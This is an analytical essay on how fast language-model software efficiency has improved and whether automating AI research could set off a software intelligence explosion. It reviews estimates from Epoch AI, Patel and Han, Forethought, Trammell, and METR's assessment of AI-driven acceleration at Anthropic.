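Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352× gain, Chinchilla scaling 3.7×, and the other innovations 2.6×. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012, and differs from the 2024 figure by a factor of 6.5. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of the total comes from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose gains both grow with compute.

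If this is right, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. The team considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, with no new ideas introduced between them. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× against ordinary transformers, so annual progress by that second measure is zero.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew a stronger conclusion from these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), calling the eight-month halving time "mostly a weird artifact of their methodology". Byrnes imagines that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and makes no further improvements, while training runs keep growing. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the 2024 method would record tenfold progress, even though the algorithms hadn't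 changed since the switch. Byrnes guesses that, apart from transformers and Chinchilla scaling, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that the 2024 dataset includes many models from after 2018. In Byrnes's hypothetical, a later transformer would perform no better than an earlier one with the same compute, so a regression could in principle detect that progress had stopped. The reply is partly right, but date and compute rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. The 2024 formula also uses the same scaling exponents for every architecture, so the transformer's steeper slope could still be counted as progress over time.

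In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that the experiments add "quite a bit of weight" to the case that efficiency gains depend on scale, but doesn't consider them a "slam-dunk". The LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP and the transformer runs no more than $10^{18}$, while the version Ho discusses extrapolates to $10^{23}$. Ho objects to extending the trend over five orders of magnitude because the pattern might change with scale.

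The sensitivity analysis by Gundlach and colleagues supports this concern. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction produces total gains from 485× to 35,860×, even with the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' scaling. The evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs is fairly strong at the sizes tested, but the 3,360× figure is only a rough extrapolation.

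### Better data

Ho thinks better data also explains much of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, efficiency would have grown a million-fold between them, which Ho finds hard to attribute to their differences in design. Citing the researcher Beren Millidge, Ho points out that developers have moved from largely uncurated web pages to text that they filter, process or generate for the tasks they care about.

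Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can produce especially large gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Part of this saving appears only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Data quality explains the benchmark-based estimates better than it explains the 2024 one. Byrnes notes that better training data only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed set of texts, which is what the 2024 paper measured. Ho isn't convinced that data quality is enough to explain the benchmark-based estimates either, because some of them try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress. But Ho also observes that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than innovations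 that need scale can.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the two sources of progress experimentally. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and collection, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was worth 3.7×. Switching from the 2019 text collection (pages that Reddit users had linked to) to a carefully filtered 2025 collection was worth 12×.

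This is direct evidence, though only at small scale, that data quality matters. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data or text written by paid experts.

### Ho's best guess and a newer estimate

In February 2026, Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, including post-training, was around 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval from 2× to 50×. This was a judgement, and Ho wrote that it "might change depending on the day". Ho bases it partly on estimates from several methods, which all show gains of several times a year. Ho also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies a rate of 2–5× a year.

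The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher and Ho's team both used Epoch's compute estimates and benchmarks that developers may have trained their models to do well on. Ho thinks the benchmark problem justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since models generalise to some extent.

In September 2026, Patel and Han published a much lower estimate. They found that the recipe and data improvements together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so the two sets of improvements partly overlap. The 1.57× is below Ho's interval, but it covers only public pre-training methods in small training runs and leaves out reasoning training, which Ho's estimate includes. Patel and Han also expect some of the innovations they tested to help more at larger scales or with longer contexts.

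## Using the estimate to forecast AI research

Ho and others compare the rate of software progress with the growth rate of the research effort behind it to work out what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. If software has improved faster than effort has grown, AI systems that improve their own software might set off accelerating progress without any new hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In their November 2025 essay, Ho and Whitfill estimated both rates and concluded that the existing data are too weak to settle the question.

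### How the feedback loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who think an explosion is fairly likely, illustrate the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continued forever, that series adds up to eight months, when efficiency in the model becomes infinite, so in practice physical limits would have to end the process earlier.

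The returns to software R&D, $r$, determine which of these cases applies. If doubling all the research done so far doubles software efficiency, $r$ is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, $r$ is 2. Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows when it is below.

Ho and Whitfill estimate $r$ with the Jones model, which economists use to relate research to productivity:

$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta} F^{\lambda}$$

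The growth rate of software efficiency $A$ is $g_A = \dot{A}/A = F^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, where $\dot{A}$ is how fast $A$ is rising and $F$ is research input. A larger $\lambda$ means that extra research input speeds up progress more, and a larger $\beta$ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as software improves. If AI systems do all the research and their number rises in proportion to $A$, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It then keeps rising if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

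Nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly. But if software has been improving at a constant rate, $F^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ must have grown equally fast, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_F}$$

### Estimating the returns

Ho and Whitfill first measured research input by counting published papers. Their central estimates of $r$ were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large.

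They then tried a measure closer to what a leading laboratory does, based on OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. Expressed as natural logarithms, OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew at about 1.3 a year (3.7×) and its headcount at about 0.85 (2.3×). To combine the two, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had \$1 billion for research compute and \$700 million for salaries, which makes the compute share 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. They took the average, 0.67. With software growth of 1.1, or 3× a year, the result is

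$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This is almost exactly at the threshold, but it describes a period when compute was growing fast. In a software intelligence explosion, only the number of AI researchers grows. Ho and Whitfill's baseline for that case is a Cobb-Douglas function, $F = K^{0.67}L^{0.33}$, where $K$ is research compute and $L$ is labour. Labour can partly make up for missing compute, but doubling it alone raises research input by only about 26%. The threshold of 1 then applies to a third of $r$, which is about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction pushes their estimates from paper counts below 1.

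Ho has since raised their best guess for software progress from 3× to 10× a year. The table shows how much this matters. It keeps Ho and Whitfill's figures for research input and varies the software rate, so only the 3× row gives their results. The first and last rows use the ends of Ho's 80% interval.

| Software progress per year | Growth rate $g_A$ | $r$ | With research compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
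| 2× | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3× | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50× | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.13 |

At 10× a year, $r$ is well above 1 if compute keeps growing but still below 1 if compute stays fixed. For $r$ to reach 1 with fixed compute, software progress would have to be a little over 30× a year, which is inside Ho's interval but far from the best guess. In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that the faster rate should raise estimates of $r$ "several-fold". In this formula, the faster rate only about doubles $r$, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of the annual rate. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up with the rise of post-training. If it did, the formula doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes a constant rate.

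### Problems with the data and the model

Ho and Whitfill put little trust in any of these estimates. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came largely from computer vision. OpenAI also draws on academic research, which a count of its own staff and compute leaves out. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate of $r$.

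Another limitation is that economists developed the Jones model for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply the number of AI researchers by orders of magnitude within a few years. Most models of an explosion also treat progress as adding AI researchers rather than making them smarter, but even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. Smarter researchers might contribute far more than additional ones, which would raise $r$, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower $r$.

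The Cobb-Douglas function could overstate how easily labour can replace compute. If neither can replace the other, fixed compute eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are, and no value of $r$ produces an explosion. Whitfill and Wu found that compute and labour look like substitutes in a simple analysis, but like strong complements once the analysis accounts for the need to run experiments at the scale of the largest models.

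Another weakness is that the Jones model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. It predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill described an early version of an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell. He develops it further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), where he argues that useful research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and compute or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work. Training runs contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can learn from each other's results.

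In Trammell's model, the effect of automation depends on how fast this coordinating technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of researchers, the conventional result holds. If it lags behind the number of researchers but improves faster than the software, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share machine-readable results. However, copies of one model share its biases, and a hundred copies may explore fewer ideas than a small team of people who disagree.

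In Trammell's model, a value of $r$ below 1 with fixed compute still counts against an explosion, but a value above 1 no longer establishes that one would happen.

### The experiments Ho and Whitfill want

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and from statistics on published models, so they propose experiments instead.

One set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han later ran a small experiment of this kind, comparing training recipes and text collections. Another set would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how many useful innovations they produce, to test directly whether a shortage of compute holds back discovery. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could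 make progress with small experiments.

The last question is the hardest to study, since testing an idea at the scale of the largest models requires enough compute to train one. Few organisations have that much, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will "solve" the debate. Trammell proposes an experiment that needs less compute. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. They could then see how many agents can work on it before they start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

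### Ho's view and the case for an explosion

By February 2026, Ho had another reason for doubt. Some models of an explosion include the compute researchers use for experiments, but Ho knew of none that treats larger training runs as a source of software progress. If much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few innovations, such as the transformer, models that attribute it all to research effort overstate $r$. AI researchers with fixed compute would not get the gains from scaling.

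They could get around this by finding innovations that improve much faster with scale, or many that help equally at every scale. Ho suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already, but accepts that far more capable researchers might succeed. Better data might also help. For example, AI systems might build better reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which developers train models. Ho and Whitfill had written that evidence that data is the main source of progress could make an explosion less likely. Ho's later argument suggests the same evidence could also make one more likely, because improving data may not require larger training runs. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

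Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than they had first thought, but that the bottlenecks weren't strong enough to rule it out. Ho expects automated research to speed up progress either way. They put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%. That much progress would take five years at 10× a year and more than ten years at 3×.

Eth and Davidson are more confident. They estimate that $r$ is currently between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. They start from an earlier Epoch estimate for image recognition, which has a median of 1.4 and a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise it by up to a factor of two for post-training and for methods that let models think faster, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measurements miss. Both adjustments are judgements, and the upper half of their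 range depends on them.

They respond to the compute bottleneck by arguing that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them sooner and extrapolate from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They make a similar argument about the months it takes to train each new model. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could use a factor of ten to make the next model more capable and the remaining factor of three to train it in a third of the time.

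These replies deal with experiments and waiting times better than with Ho's point about scale. Forethought acknowledges a version of that point, which is that growing hardware may have let people make the easy improvements at each new scale, and that this would stop once hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson treat the question as open, but point out that software progress could be fast even while slowing down. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, efficiency improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

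### Measuring how much research AI does

These arguments concern what happens after AI systems automate research. To track how close AI is to doing that, forecasters usually extrapolate something easier to measure, such as effective compute or the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an Epoch AI paper by Denain, Kwon and Ho, proposed tracking the research work directly.

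O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, and economists use it to estimate which jobs AI will affect. Its descriptions are too broad for forecasting AI research. The first task it gives for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost anything an AI researcher does. Ho and their coauthors instead listed more than sixty tasks in six categories, covering the research cycle at a leading AI company. The category for running things includes watching training runs for problems, keeping computing clusters working and keeping finished models available to users. The team split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

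They rated each task on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises |
| 5 | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

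Forecasters could track the share of tasks at each level, survey researchers about how much AI helps with each one, or sort a company's records of AI use by task. Ho and their coauthors describe their ratings as quite subjective. The list also reflects how people do research today, and automated research might not need every task on it. AI systems may have no use for summary memos, for instance, if they can share results in other ways.

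Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included figures of this kind. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company used an automation scale Epoch had proposed. The levels match those in the June essay. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 378 detailed types. Its model Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

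That is a very fast rise, but the 26% doesn't mean that human effort fell by 26% or that the work went 26% faster. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so much of it was only one level below "leads", and a modest improvement could move many tasks to that level at once. Claude was also rating its own contribution.

### Evidence from inside one laboratory

The strongest recent challenge to Ho's scepticism comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

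In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic by 1.7×. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

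They reached this forecast in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending Anthropic's automation levels predicts one in late 2027. Keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. The prediction is later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

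METR's estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of it. The estimate also depends on which developers' models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast for models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of the increase, these figures imply speed-ups from AI of about 1.7× and 1.3× respectively.

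A speed-up of either size is compatible with Ho's view, because Ho expected AI to accelerate research but doubts that the acceleration would sustain itself without more compute. METR was studying a company that could still add compute, so its estimate doesn't directly test this doubt. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against the strong bottlenecks Ho expected, although a bottleneck could still appear once AI does much more of the work. Ho made the 15% estimate nine months before METR's report.

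### Forecasts with nearer dates

Ho has also made shorter-term forecasts. In August 2025, Ho and Berg expected high returns to reasoning training for at least another year. That year has now passed. METR found faster improvement at Anthropic after October 2025, which is consistent with the forecast but supports it only weakly, because METR's estimate doesn't separate reasoning training from other sources of improvement.

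In September 2025, Edelman, Ho, Denain and Sevilla predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 had used less. Judging this forecast requires an estimate of GPT-6's training compute, not just its benchmark scores.
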